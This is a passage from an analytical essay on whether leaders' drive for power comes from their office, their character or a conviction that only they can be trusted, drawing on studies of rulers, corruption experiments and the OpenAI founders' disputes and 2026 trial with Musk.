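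The comparison with George W. Bush weakens that last judgement. Bush belonged to the same party, held the same office and relied on the same expansive legal theory of presidential power, but Howell and Moe call him "a pale imitation" of what came later. They attribute the difference to the rise of right-wing populism among Republican voters. It could also be attributed to the two men's characters, and two presidents are too few to show which explanation is right.

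The shared wish for a legacy could also come from selection rather than from the office, since people who don't care about their place in history may rarely endure a presidential campaign.

### When leaving office is dangerous

Many rulers, unlike American presidents, cannot expect a comfortable retirement. Their fear of what will happen to them after they leave office gives them a reason to hold on to power that has little to do with enjoying it. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, examined 2,130 leaders from 164 countries between 1919 and 2003. Among those who left in a regular way, such as by losing an election or reaching a term limit, about 8 per cent had suffered exile, prison or death within a year. The figure was 80 per cent among those whom opponents removed irregularly, usually through a coup, a revolt or an assassination.

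*Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza) extended the data to 188 countries and the years 1875 to 2004, with much the same result.

| How the leader left | Leaders | No punishment | Exile | Prison | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular exit | 1,893 | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Irregular removal | 567 | 19% | 43% | 18% | 20% |
| Removal by a foreign state | 72 | 22% | 54% | 22% | 1% |

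These figures show that rulers who leave peacefully are usually safe, but they combine very different kinds of leader. Many of those who retired safely were democratic leaders whose successors had neither the wish nor the means to punish them. A dictator who has jailed his opponents cannot assume that he would be equally safe, and he can put little trust in a successor's promise to leave him alone once he has given up the army. The risks also vary by region. According to Democratic Audit's *It's distasteful* (2016), 23 per cent of deposed rulers in sub-Saharan Africa since the end of the Cold War went into exile, about 8 per cent went to jail, and 5 per cent lost their lives.

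This fear can affect a ruler's decisions about war as well as the decision to stay in office. In earlier work, Goemans concluded that the leaders of Germany and Russia kept fighting the First World War, after they realised they were losing, because of what they expected to happen to them after a defeat. *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, by Debs and Goemans, presents a formal model in which leaders are more willing to make peaceful concessions when losing office would harm them less.

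People sought the presidency of Haiti even though 64 per cent of its past leaders were punished after leaving office. In 1915 a mob dragged one president out of the French legation and tore him to pieces. Goemans and colleagues suggest that people still wanted the post because whoever held power might persecute a prominent politician who did not, and because the presidency at least offered a chance to get rich. Under those conditions even a fairly timid politician might try to seize power.

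Some rulers leave when offered a way out. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, calls exile a historical "golden parachute" and notes that Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines retired to Hawaii. Idi Amin fled Uganda in 1979 and lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya fought to the death in 2011, although, as Krcmaric points out, several states had offered him sanctuary. Some commentators blamed the threat of international prosecution, which could have followed Gaddafi abroad. Amin never had to consider that threat. The two men may also have differed in character.

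Term limits allow a comparison across many more leaders. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* reports that at least a third of incumbents who reached their term limit tried to stay in office. Outside the world's strongest democracies, about half did. None of them ignored the constitution outright. In about two-thirds of the attempts, the leader tried to amend it, and several other leaders asked the courts to interpret the limit so that it no longer applied.

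Baturo (2010), in *The Stakes of Losing Office, Term Limits and Democracy*, explains the variation in whether presidents evade term limits by what each stood to lose. Office is worth more where the public sector is large and corruption is common, and Fruhstorfer, in *Costs and Benefits of Accepting Presidential Term Limits*, adds that presidents who leave can lose protection from prosecution. Weak courts and legislatures also make it easier to stay, so a high rate of evasion might reflect opportunity as much as fear. Baturo accounts for this by comparing presidents under similar constraints. Another difficulty remains, because corrupt presidents helped to create the prosecutions they fear. Their fear of leaving can explain why they stay in office, but it doesn't excuse their earlier corruption.

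### Xi Jinping and the party's mandate

*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* lists China's Xi Jinping among the leaders who extended their time in office through a constitutional amendment. In 2018 the national legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the two-term limit on the presidency. The presidency is largely ceremonial, and the constitution had never limited terms in the more powerful posts, the leadership of the Communist Party and of the military commission. But the same person usually held all three, so the change signalled that Xi meant to stay. In 2022 he took a third term as party leader.

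In "China in Xi's 'New Era'" (2018), Susan Shirk, a political scientist who once oversaw China policy at the US State Department, described Xi's rule as a return to personalistic leadership. After Mao Zedong's death, Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues had tried to prevent another dictatorship by introducing fixed terms and retirement ages and dividing authority among senior leaders. Shirk argues that Xi dismantled many of these limits. Those who blame personal ambition point out that he removed them step by step, took charge of many policy committees himself and named no successor.

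The opposing view is that the party wanted a stronger leader because collective leadership was failing. Shirk's own book *Overreach* (2022) supplies much of the evidence. Under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, powerful ministries and interest groups pursued their own agendas, and the top leadership did little to restrain them. In early 2012 Chongqing's police chief fled to an American consulate with evidence that Bo Xilai's wife had murdered a British businessman. Bo was the city's party boss and a contender for national leadership. That November Hu warned the party congress that corruption could prove fatal to the party.

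The timing of Xi's first gains supports this explanation. At the congress where he took over, the party cut its top committee from nine members to seven, which made it easier to lead. Hu also handed over the military commission at once, whereas his own predecessor had kept it for nearly two years. Xi was just taking office and could hardly have imposed these changes alone. His colleagues apparently wanted him to be stronger than Hu had been.

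A mandate to repair the party explains the decisions of 2012 better than it explains the 2018 amendment. Curbing corruption and unruly ministries required a strong leader for a time, but not obviously one without a successor. The dangers of leaving office may help explain the amendment. The anti-corruption campaign sent Zhou Yongkang, a former security chief, to prison for life and punished huge numbers of other officials. Anyone who led it, whether out of ambition or duty, would have had powerful enemies and a reason to worry about retirement.

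Joseph Torigian, a historian of Communist elites, argues in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022) that Deng defeated Mao's chosen successor through personal prestige, damaging information about rivals and influence over the army, not by winning majority support in the leadership for his policies under agreed rules. If Torigian is right, the collective system was always weaker than the dispute assumes, and Xi had fewer constraints to overthrow. On his account, the party had long depended on a dominant leader, so the role Xi inherited already encouraged its holder to dominate.

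Torigian's biography of Xi's father, *The Party's Interests Come First* (2025), also suggests that the choice between ambition and mandate is too simple. The party persecuted the father for years, yet he remained devoted to it. Someone raised in that tradition could sincerely see his own dominance as a service to the party, in which case whether he acted for himself or for the party may have no clear answer. It is also impossible to test whether a different man, given the post in 2012, would have acted as Xi did.

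### Does holding power change people?

An experiment that assigns power at random can separate the effect of power from the kind of person who obtains it, which histories of single leaders cannot do. Samuel Bendahan, Christian Zehnder and colleagues ran one in "Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone" (2015). They made some participants leaders, who decided how much to pay themselves and their followers. A leader could choose an option that benefited the group, or one that raised the leader's own earnings while reducing the group's total. The researchers varied how many followers each leader had and how much freedom the leader had to choose.

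In the first experiment, with 478 participants, having more followers and more freedom each made leaders more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. In the second, with 240 participants, leaders made repeated decisions. Those who had scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time. Leaders with both high power and high testosterone were the most corrupt, so the position affected some people more than others.

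Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found a sharper difference between people in "Does Power Corrupt or Enable?" (2012). They measured moral identity, or how central being a moral person is to someone's self-image. They then asked 102 students to write about either a time they had held power or an ordinary day, and let each take 0 to 10 points from a shared pool. More points meant a better chance of winning $100, but the pool would run out if everyone took too many. Of the students who wrote about power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5. Feeling powerful made the first group more selfish and the second less selfish. A survey of working adults showed the same pattern.

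Bendahan's results are better evidence for the influence of office, because his leaders really controlled other people's money, while DeCelles's students only recalled having power in a writing exercise. Attempts to repeat the effects of such exercises have had mixed results. Neither team measured whether people with power try to get more of it, which is the conduct at issue here. A leader who pays himself too much is abusing his position, but he may not want more power. An hour in a laboratory is also a poor substitute for ten years among people who depend on your favour, although I expect the longer experience to have a larger effect.

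### The Stanford prison study

The Stanford prison experiment is the most famous evidence that a role can drive people's conduct, but it is also some of the weakest. In August 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned 24 young men to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison in a university basement. He planned to run it for two weeks but stopped after six days because some guards were humiliating the prisoners and several prisoners had broken down. Zimbardo concluded that the situation had made ordinary people cruel.

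Thibault Le Texier studied archival recordings and papers and interviewed participants for "Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment" (2019). He found that the experimenters had given the guards far more direction than the published accounts suggested. They told the guards how to treat the prisoners, supplied many of the rules, and did not make clear that the guards were also subjects of the study. On one recording, the student acting as warden urges a reluctant guard to be tougher. Zimbardo replied that his team had told the guards to keep order but had not told them to be cruel.

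Le Texier's findings contradict the claim that a uniform and a title were enough to produce the abuse. But they fit Katz and Kahn's account fairly well, since the guards were responding to people in authority who told them what a guard should be like. In 2002 Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran another mock prison, for the BBC, without coaching the guards. Those guards never identified with their role, and the prisoners overthrew them.

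In "Revisiting the Stanford Prison Experiment" (2007), Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland looked at who volunteers for such a study. They placed one newspaper advertisement for "a psychological study of prison life", close to Zimbardo's wording, and another that left out the words about prison. People who answered the prison advertisement scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism, narcissism and the wish to see some groups dominate others, and lower on empathy and altruism. This difference could explain why Zimbardo's group turned so nasty so quickly, but not why his guards behaved differently from his prisoners, because he had assigned both roles at random from the same volunteers.

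Participants in Zimbardo's prison experiment did not choose whether to be guards or prisoners, whereas presidents and founders choose to pursue their posts, often for decades. Voters, parties and investors then choose among them.

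## The case that the leader's character drives the conduct

The dispositional argument starts with who becomes a leader. Ambitious people are more likely to want the top posts, and investors and parties often prefer the most driven candidates. Once in post, leaders have a good deal of freedom, and some use it to demand more control than their situation requires. This last step matters most, because if a leader loved power but did only what the job demanded, her love of power would not explain her conduct.

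### Who wants to work for the state

In "Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service" (2017), Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang tested whether government work attracts dishonest people. They asked 669 final-year university students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results, and paid them more for higher totals. They could not prove that any one student had lied, but they could compare the reported totals with the average of 147 expected from honest reports. More than a third of the students reported a total that an honest player would reach less than 1 per cent of the time. Students with above-median totals were about 6 per cent more likely to want a government job.

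Hanna and Wang also gave the game to 165 government nurses. Those who reported higher totals were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work, so the game seems to measure something relevant to conduct on the job.

Sebastian Barfort and three co-authors found the opposite in Denmark. For "Sustaining Honesty in Public Service" (2019), they asked 862 students at the University of Copenhagen to guess the roll of a die dozens of times. They paid more for correct guesses and did not check whether students reported their guesses truthfully. Students who cheated less were more likely to want a career in public service, while those who cheated more cared more about money and preferred the private sector.

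The two results are consistent if people choose jobs that offer what they want. An Indian government job is secure, often pays better than private work, and may offer chances to take bribes. A Danish official earns less than a corporate lawyer and has few such chances. Someone who mainly wants money would seek a government job in India but avoid one in Denmark. Barfort and his colleagues estimated that higher public salaries would attract more dishonest candidates in Denmark.

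Comparing two countries cannot show which institution makes the difference. Corruption alone probably doesn't explain it. Corruption is widespread in Russia, yet Jordan Gans-Morse found that students at a leading Russian university who wanted public careers were less willing to cheat than their classmates. Pay, prestige and the quality of other available jobs must matter too.

None of these researchers studied people who want to be president, and cheating at dice is different from wanting power, but the same mechanism applies. A post that offers great power with few limits gives people who want such power more reason to pursue it, so the institution that designed the post is partly responsible for the character of the people who seek it.

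### Whom employers, parties and investors choose

David McClelland and Richard Boyatzis came closer to measuring a power motive in "Leadership Motive Pattern and Long-Term Success in Management" (1982). New managers at AT&T had written short stories about pictures, and the researchers scored the stories for concern with influencing others, concern with being liked, and self-restraint. Among managers in non-technical jobs, those who combined a fairly strong need for power with self-restraint and little need to be liked had risen higher 8 and 16 years later. The pattern did not predict promotion in technical jobs, which weakens the case for applying it to the heads of AI laboratories.

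Groups may also mistake confidence for ability. In "Narcissism and Leadership" (2015), Emily Grijalva and colleagues pooled earlier research and found that narcissists were somewhat more likely than others to become leaders, mostly because they were more extraverted, though they were no better at leading. But political parties can choose capable people. "Who Becomes a Politician?" (2017), by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, used Swedish military enlistment tests and found that politicians had scored above the general population on intelligence and leadership.

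In "Which CEO Characteristics and Abilities Matter?" (2012), Steven Kaplan, Mark Klebanov and Morten Sorensen studied detailed assessments of 316 candidates for chief executive at companies backed by buyout and venture capital funds. Companies did better under chief executives with high general ability and strong "execution" skills, which included speed, persistence and aggressiveness. An investor who wanted only a good return might therefore pick an aggressive leader without caring whether she also enjoyed power.

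These findings make it plausible that people at the top want power more than most people do, but they don't show that any particular leader acts on that desire. To show that, we need a case in which the people involved had several ways to meet the same need and someone insisted on control.

### What the founders of OpenAI wanted in 2017

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders had agreed that a nonprofit probably could not raise enough money for computing power. The need for capital still left them real discretion, including over who should be in charge. Over the next two years they considered a for-profit company under Elon Musk's control, larger donations to the nonprofit, a sale of digital tokens and a merger with Musk's car company, Tesla. In 2019 OpenAI instead chose a company with capped profits under the nonprofit's authority, which went on to raise billions.

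OpenAI (2024) published many of the messages from the negotiation, with its own account of events. In a text exchange between Greg Brockman and Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between with Musk, Musk was described as "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60 per cent of the new company. He also said he would need to be chief executive. In an email on 13 September, he proposed to appoint four directors, while Sam Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly, because the board would grow to 12 or perhaps 16 members. His four seats would then carry a third or a quarter of the votes.

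Musk's rules did not guarantee that the board would grow. Each new director would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so on a board of seven any two could block a newcomer. Musk would have appointed four of the seven. The other founders could also have blocked newcomers, but that would have preserved his majority. If Musk had changed his mind about sharing control, the rules would have let him keep it. This may have been an oversight, since he wrote the email after midnight, said he was very tired and called the plan approximate.

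Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted, but on 20 September they sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts" explaining their doubts about both men. They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had assured them that he did not want to control the final AGI, but they thought his behaviour in the negotiation showed that absolute control was extremely important to him. They feared he would keep it as the company made progress, whatever he intended at the time.

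Their example was the title of chief executive. By their account, Musk said he needed the title so that everyone would know he was in charge, but also said he hated being a chief executive. This suggests that he wanted something that came with the job. But being visibly in charge has practical uses, such as stopping staff and investors from taking their complaints elsewhere. Musk was also OpenAI's biggest financial backer, and backers often ask for control. The board rules are better evidence for the two men's fear, because those rules would have given Musk the same opportunity whatever his character.

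Sutskever and Brockman had less evidence about Altman's motives. They wrote that they could not fully trust his judgement because they did not understand his "cost function", an engineer's term for what a system tries to minimise. They couldn't see why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

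Someone whose stated reasons keep changing may be hiding the real one, or may have several and drop those that fail to persuade. Sutskever and Brockman put their doubts to Altman as questions, without claiming to know the answers. They also praised him for standing his ground on long-term control of AGI when they had been ready to ignore the issue. His resistance protected OpenAI from being dominated by one man, but it also preserved his own chance of leading it.

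The best evidence that character drives the conduct comes from comparing the four founders. All faced the same shortage of money and the same fear of Google, yet two competed to be chief executive, while the other two said they would give up equity and personal control and make themselves easy to fire. But their positions also differed, since Musk was offering most of the money and Altman had experience running organisations.

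Brockman's private notes also make the contrast less clear. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Brockman wrote that month, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. He thought Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) responds that Musk's lawyers picked snippets from the journal that mean something different in context. But in their email, Brockman and Sutskever had also admitted that the prospect of a financial return had kept them from pressing the question of control.

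### The replies, and what the men did next

Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough. He told them to either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool giving them free money for a start-up. Within the hour he withdrew the earlier offer. Altman replied the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Zilis told Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Sutskever and Brockman, had found their messages inconsistent and at times childish, and wanted ten days away to think.

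A man who would accept nothing less than control might have written Musk's reply, but so might a donor who believed his partners had gone back on a deal and were about to take the project he had paid for. Altman's reply is even weaker evidence of motive, since he gave up little by supporting the nonprofit once Musk had withdrawn the alternative.

Musk's later conduct is more informative because it covers several settings. In early 2018 he proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, and when that failed he left. OpenAI says he later declined several offers of equity in its new company, which someone who only wanted a share of the profits would have had good reason to accept. He founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023, and in 2025 he made an unsolicited offer of $97 billion for control of OpenAI. Kelley told observers to look for this kind of consistency across positions. It is evidence of a lasting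 disposition, though a lasting belief that nobody else could be trusted would have led to much the same conduct.

Musk describes his aims in 2017 differently. In *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026), he compares the plan to Tesla, where he once had a majority stake and now owns about 15 per cent. The comparison shows that he can accept a smaller shareholding, but it is weaker evidence that he gives up control, since he still runs Tesla. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports his view that the other founders "really wanted" a for-profit in which they owned as much as possible.

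By Altman's account, Musk never meant to give up control. He testified that Musk first suggested taking 90 per cent of the equity, according to CTV News. In Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), he recalls that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. He also recalls that when the others asked what would happen if Musk died, Musk suggested that control might pass to his children. If Altman is right about the contract, the refusal is stronger evidence that Musk meant to keep control than the remark about his children, because a man who planned to give up control anyway would have lost little by promising it in writing.

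Even Altman attributed Musk's conduct only partly to a love of power. Quartz (2026) reports that he gave two causes, Musk's unwillingness to trust other people with important decisions and his personal rule of joining only ventures he controlled. The rule sounds like a taste for control, but the distrust is closer to the conviction view.

### What the trial decided

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Each side attacked the other's motives before the jury. Musk's lawyers argued that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity to enrich themselves, and spent much of their time questioning Altman's honesty. In CP24's *Lawyers for Elon Musk and OpenAI make their final case* (2026), Musk's lawyer Steven Molo counts five witnesses, including Musk, who had said under oath that Altman was a liar. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy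 told the jury that Musk had "wanted dominion over AGI", and the company also argued that he was suing to help xAI.

Much of this testimony has little bearing on power, because people lie for many reasons. The most relevant evidence against Altman came from Helen Toner, a member of the board that dismissed him in 2023. The Associated Press's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026) quotes her describing a pattern of behaviour that included "his resistance of board oversight". A leader who resists oversight is protecting his own power. However, Altman disputes that he was dishonest, and a chief executive in a fierce race might resist a slow board whatever his character.

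The claim that the two men wanted money has more support in Brockman's case than in Altman's. Brockman disclosed at the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion. Altman said he had no direct stake, only an indirect one through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. That makes wealth a less likely explanation for how hard Altman fought to keep the job, but power, status and belief in the mission remain possible motives.

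Nearly everyone who testified had a stake in the outcome or an old quarrel with one of the two men. The 2017 email is more trustworthy in that respect, because Sutskever and Brockman wrote it years before the lawsuit, expressed doubts about both men, and still hoped to work with them. But they were also bargaining and had their own reasons to want Musk to have less control.

On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. They did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims (Associated Press, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict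 a "calendar technicality"*, 2026). Because the case was decided on the deadline, the court made no finding about why either man had wanted control. A ruling on the merits might not have made one either, since the main questions were whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust and whether its leaders had unjustly enriched themselves.

### The price founders pay for control

We can't tell from one bitter negotiation how common such behaviour is, but the business scholar Noam Wasserman has studied the same choice across thousands of companies. In "The Founder's Dilemma" (2008), he argued that most founders cannot be both "rich" and "king". To build a valuable company they need other people's money and talent, and those people want a say in return.

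In Wasserman's sample of 212 American start-ups, half the founders were no longer chief executive by the time the company was three years old, and fewer than a quarter were still in charge when it went public. Four out of five founders who gave up the post did so under pressure. Investors thus select leaders both when they decide whom to fund and when they decide whom to remove. The founders who stay may be the most able, but they may also be those who fought hardest to stay or secured enough votes at the start.

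In "The Throne vs. the Kingdom" (2017), Wasserman examined 6,130 American start-ups. He compared the value investors placed on each company before adding their money with two kinds of founder control: being chief executive and controlling the board. Each additional kind of control went with a valuation 17 to 22 per cent lower. At 20 per cent a step, if a start-up whose founder had neither kind were worth $100 million, a similar company would be worth $80 million if its founder had one and $64 million if its founder had both.

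The dispositional reading is that these founders like being in charge and are willing to give up money for it. If they wanted control only as a means to wealth, we would expect fewer of them to keep it at that price. This reading depends on two assumptions, that control caused the low valuation and that the founders knew what it would cost them. Many founders are overconfident, and some probably believed their company would be worth more with them at the top.

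The causation could also run the other way. In "Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success" (2003), a study of 202 internet start-ups, Wasserman found that founders were more likely to be replaced after a success, such as finishing the product or raising a new round of money. A successful company needs different skills from its leader, and its new investors have the power to bring in someone who has them. A struggling company may attract nobody willing or able to push its founder out. Founders would then keep control because the company was worth little. Wasserman allowed for measurable differences between companies, but he couldn't observe what the same start-up would have been worth under someone else.

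Reverse causation probably explains part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it, because some founders openly bargain for control. But even a founder who knowingly gave up a fifth of her company's value may not have a taste for power. She might want to stop investors from selling the company, dropping a line of research or weakening a safety rule. Because a valuation measures what investors expect to earn and not what she was trying to protect, she looks the same in Wasserman's figures as a founder who simply enjoys being king.

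## The case that leaders believe only they can be trusted with control

A founder who fights to keep control of her company may distrust the people who would otherwise get it. The conviction view applies this explanation to the whole AI race. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) gives its fullest recent statement in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*. He had been reading a review copy of Roose's book and took its major theme to be the rivalry between Amodei, Altman and Musk. Cowen argues that each of them believes the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI, and that the world would do best if his own company won. A leader who believes this sees no conflict between his own interest and everyone else's. Cowen concludes that we should believe these men when they say their motives are altruistic, even though selfish motives would lead them to act the same way.

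He calls the leaders selfish in the sense that they want power, by which he means the ability to achieve things, not necessarily by coercion. He also thinks they sincerely worry about safety but worry more about losing the race.

Cowen says it is too cynical to think the leaders are just after money, since each already has plenty. That is a weak argument, because rich people often go on wanting money, and even if money were ruled out, the motive could still be status or the enjoyment of power. He also does not test whether the leaders believe what they say, but infers it from how strongly they distrust one another.

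### Why Cowen watches the spending

Cowen was writing when AI leaders were talking about a pause. Two days earlier, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) had reported Altman's view that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. Cowen responded that compute, or computing power, was "the real variable to watch". Leaders can talk about a pause without spending money, but chips and data centres are costly, and the race to invest in them was intensifying. He thinks any theory of these leaders that can't explain the spending has failed.

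The spending is evidence against the idea that leaders mainly want to slow down, although a leader could want everyone to slow down and still buy chips in case nobody did. It is much less useful for choosing between conviction, a power motive and competition, because all three predict it. OpenAI has given more than one reason for its spending. In *Our principles*, the company says it buys huge amounts of compute on relatively small revenue because of a "fundamental belief". On his blog in September 2025, Altman described a factory that could produce a gigawatt (roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor) of new AI infrastructure every week. He hoped it would help AI cure cancer, but he also called more compute "the literal key to increasing revenue".

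### How distrust makes a leader hurry

A sincere belief that a rival would do worse can lead a leader to the same choice as vanity. Suppose a leader rates the future at 100 if her company builds AGI first, at 60 if her only rival does, and at 0 if there is a catastrophe. If she goes slowly, the two companies have equal chances of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent. If she hurries, her chance of winning rises to 60 per cent and the risk of catastrophe to 13 per cent. Going slowly is worth 0.90 × 80 = 72 to her and hurrying is worth 0.87 × 84, or about 73, so she hurries, believing that this is better for the world.

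If she thought better of her rival and rated its victory at 90, going slowly would be worth 85.5 and hurrying 83.5, so she would wait. Her choice switches at a rating of about 71. So a moderate change in her opinion of one competitor, an opinion she probably can't check, reverses her decision.

Suppose a vain leader thinks the rival would do nearly as well as she would. She rates its victory at 90 for the world but subtracts 30 because she would hate to lose. That brings her back to 60, so she hurries too, and no observer could tell the two leaders apart by their speed.

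The rival can make the same calculation, so two leaders who distrust each other can end up in the kind of race Armstrong and colleagues modelled, even if neither is vain.

### Altman's ring of power

Altman offered his own version of the conviction view in a blog post on 10 April 2026, hours after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes his explanation of the "Shakespearean drama" between AI companies. He compared "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", rather than AGI itself, to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its wearer power over others and corrupts almost everyone who touches it. He thought this philosophy made people do crazy things. The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* reports that his solution was to share the technology widely and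 "for no one to have the ring".

In Cowen's account, leaders act on a belief. In Altman's, the idea of controlling AGI takes hold of people and changes how they behave, even if they are sincere. Tolkien's wizard Gandalf refuses the ring for this reason. He knows he would want to use it to do good, and expects that wish to ruin him. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay inspired by *The Lord of the Rings*, argues that even if the holder of such power were benevolent, everyone else would live at the holder's mercy.

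The post also served Altman's interests. His trial against Musk was approaching, and TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes him as proud of refusing Musk "unilateral control" of OpenAI. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to be "a voice and a stakeholder" without having all the power, and that the democratic process should remain more powerful than companies. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* replied that OpenAI had lobbied against a California safety bill, tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act, and backed an Illinois bill limiting its own liability. (The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) A company's lobbying to reduce its own accountability fits poorly with Altman's warning, although a company can oppose a bad law without opposing democracy.

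Altman has at least been consistent in what he says. In June 2025 he wrote that superintelligence should not be too concentrated with any person, company or country, and he had told Musk much the same ten years earlier.

### From Google to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails* says DeepMind's success was probably one of the major reasons for OpenAI's founding. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* supports that. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

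A month later Altman sent Musk a plan for a foundation that would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that required when it wasn't obvious. He proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. His remedy for Google's control thus gave him and Musk two of the five seats. Still, five people can check one another, and Altman wanted the researchers' financial rewards to be independent of what they built so that money would not distort their decisions.

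The distrust soon produced a race for staff. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI was announced, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make everyone "massive counteroffers", and suggested raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk had already insisted on announcing a $1 billion commitment, because a smaller sum would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. The month before, Brockman had hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company. By February 2016, Musk was writing that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

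The title of Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* describes the correspondence well. Private messages are better evidence of sincerity than a blog post, since Musk was not performing for the public when he complained about his stress. But Altman was trying to win the support of a very rich man who already feared Google, so he had good reason to dwell on that fear. The emails are poor evidence about Hassabis, because the phrase about one mind ruling the world is Musk's description of him.

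People who distrusted OpenAI founded the next two companies. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI partly over safety and started Anthropic with people they trusted. Musk told Fox News in April 2023 that OpenAI had become closed and profit-seeking, and accused it of training its AI to lie. He also complained that Google co-founder Larry Page had not taken safety seriously. He promised a "third option" and launched xAI that July.

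### How one leader's precaution becomes another's evidence

OpenAI's founders presented openness as a protection against Google. In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted warned Musk that giving AI away was "actually very dangerous". Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit, and that it was fine not to share the science, although sharing helped with recruitment for the time being. Musk replied "Yup". Seven years later he cited OpenAI's secrecy, which he had once accepted as a precaution, as a reason to distrust it. He also objected to its pursuit of profit and its ties to Microsoft, so he wasn't simply contradicting himself.

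Musk feared a dictatorship under Hassabis. In their 2017 email, which Tech Emails lists among the trial exhibits, Sutskever and Brockman raised the same fear about Musk. In March 2023 Musk incorporated xAI and then signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. A rival could easily read the letter as a request for time to catch up, even if Musk was sincere.

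OpenAI now criticizes Anthropic in a similar way. In an April 2026 memo to staff, quoted by Platformer, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote that Anthropic's story rested on "fear, restriction, and the idea that a small group of elites should control AI". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called that a caricature and said it encouraged tribalism when the companies needed to cooperate on safety. In August Altman warned that people who "feel a need to protect the world" might trade away a lot of liberty for safety and leave a few people in control. In *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, Wheatley (2026) writes that Altman almost certainly had Amodei in mind.

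Amodei has asked governments for more regulation, and Anthropic has never released a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download. Both are ordinary caution if these models are as dangerous as he says, but to a competitor they look like a way for Anthropic to keep control of the technology. The accusation is partly a sales argument, since Dresser's memo was about beating a competitor and OpenAI keeps its own best models closed too.

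Distrust could justify much more drastic precautions. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Altman told employees in October about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI. Someone convinced that every rival would cause a catastrophe might consider this a safety measure, but the rivals would see an attack and have reason to get ahead before anyone could try it. Scholars of international relations call the same pattern between states a security dilemma.

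### Sincere belief and self-deception

Three rivals can't all be right that the world would do best under their own control. That doesn't prove they are deceiving themselves. Someone who trusted OpenAI would have had little reason to leave and found Anthropic, so the industry would end up with founders who distrust one another even if each had weighed the evidence honestly. But experiments show that people's beliefs also shift towards what suits them.

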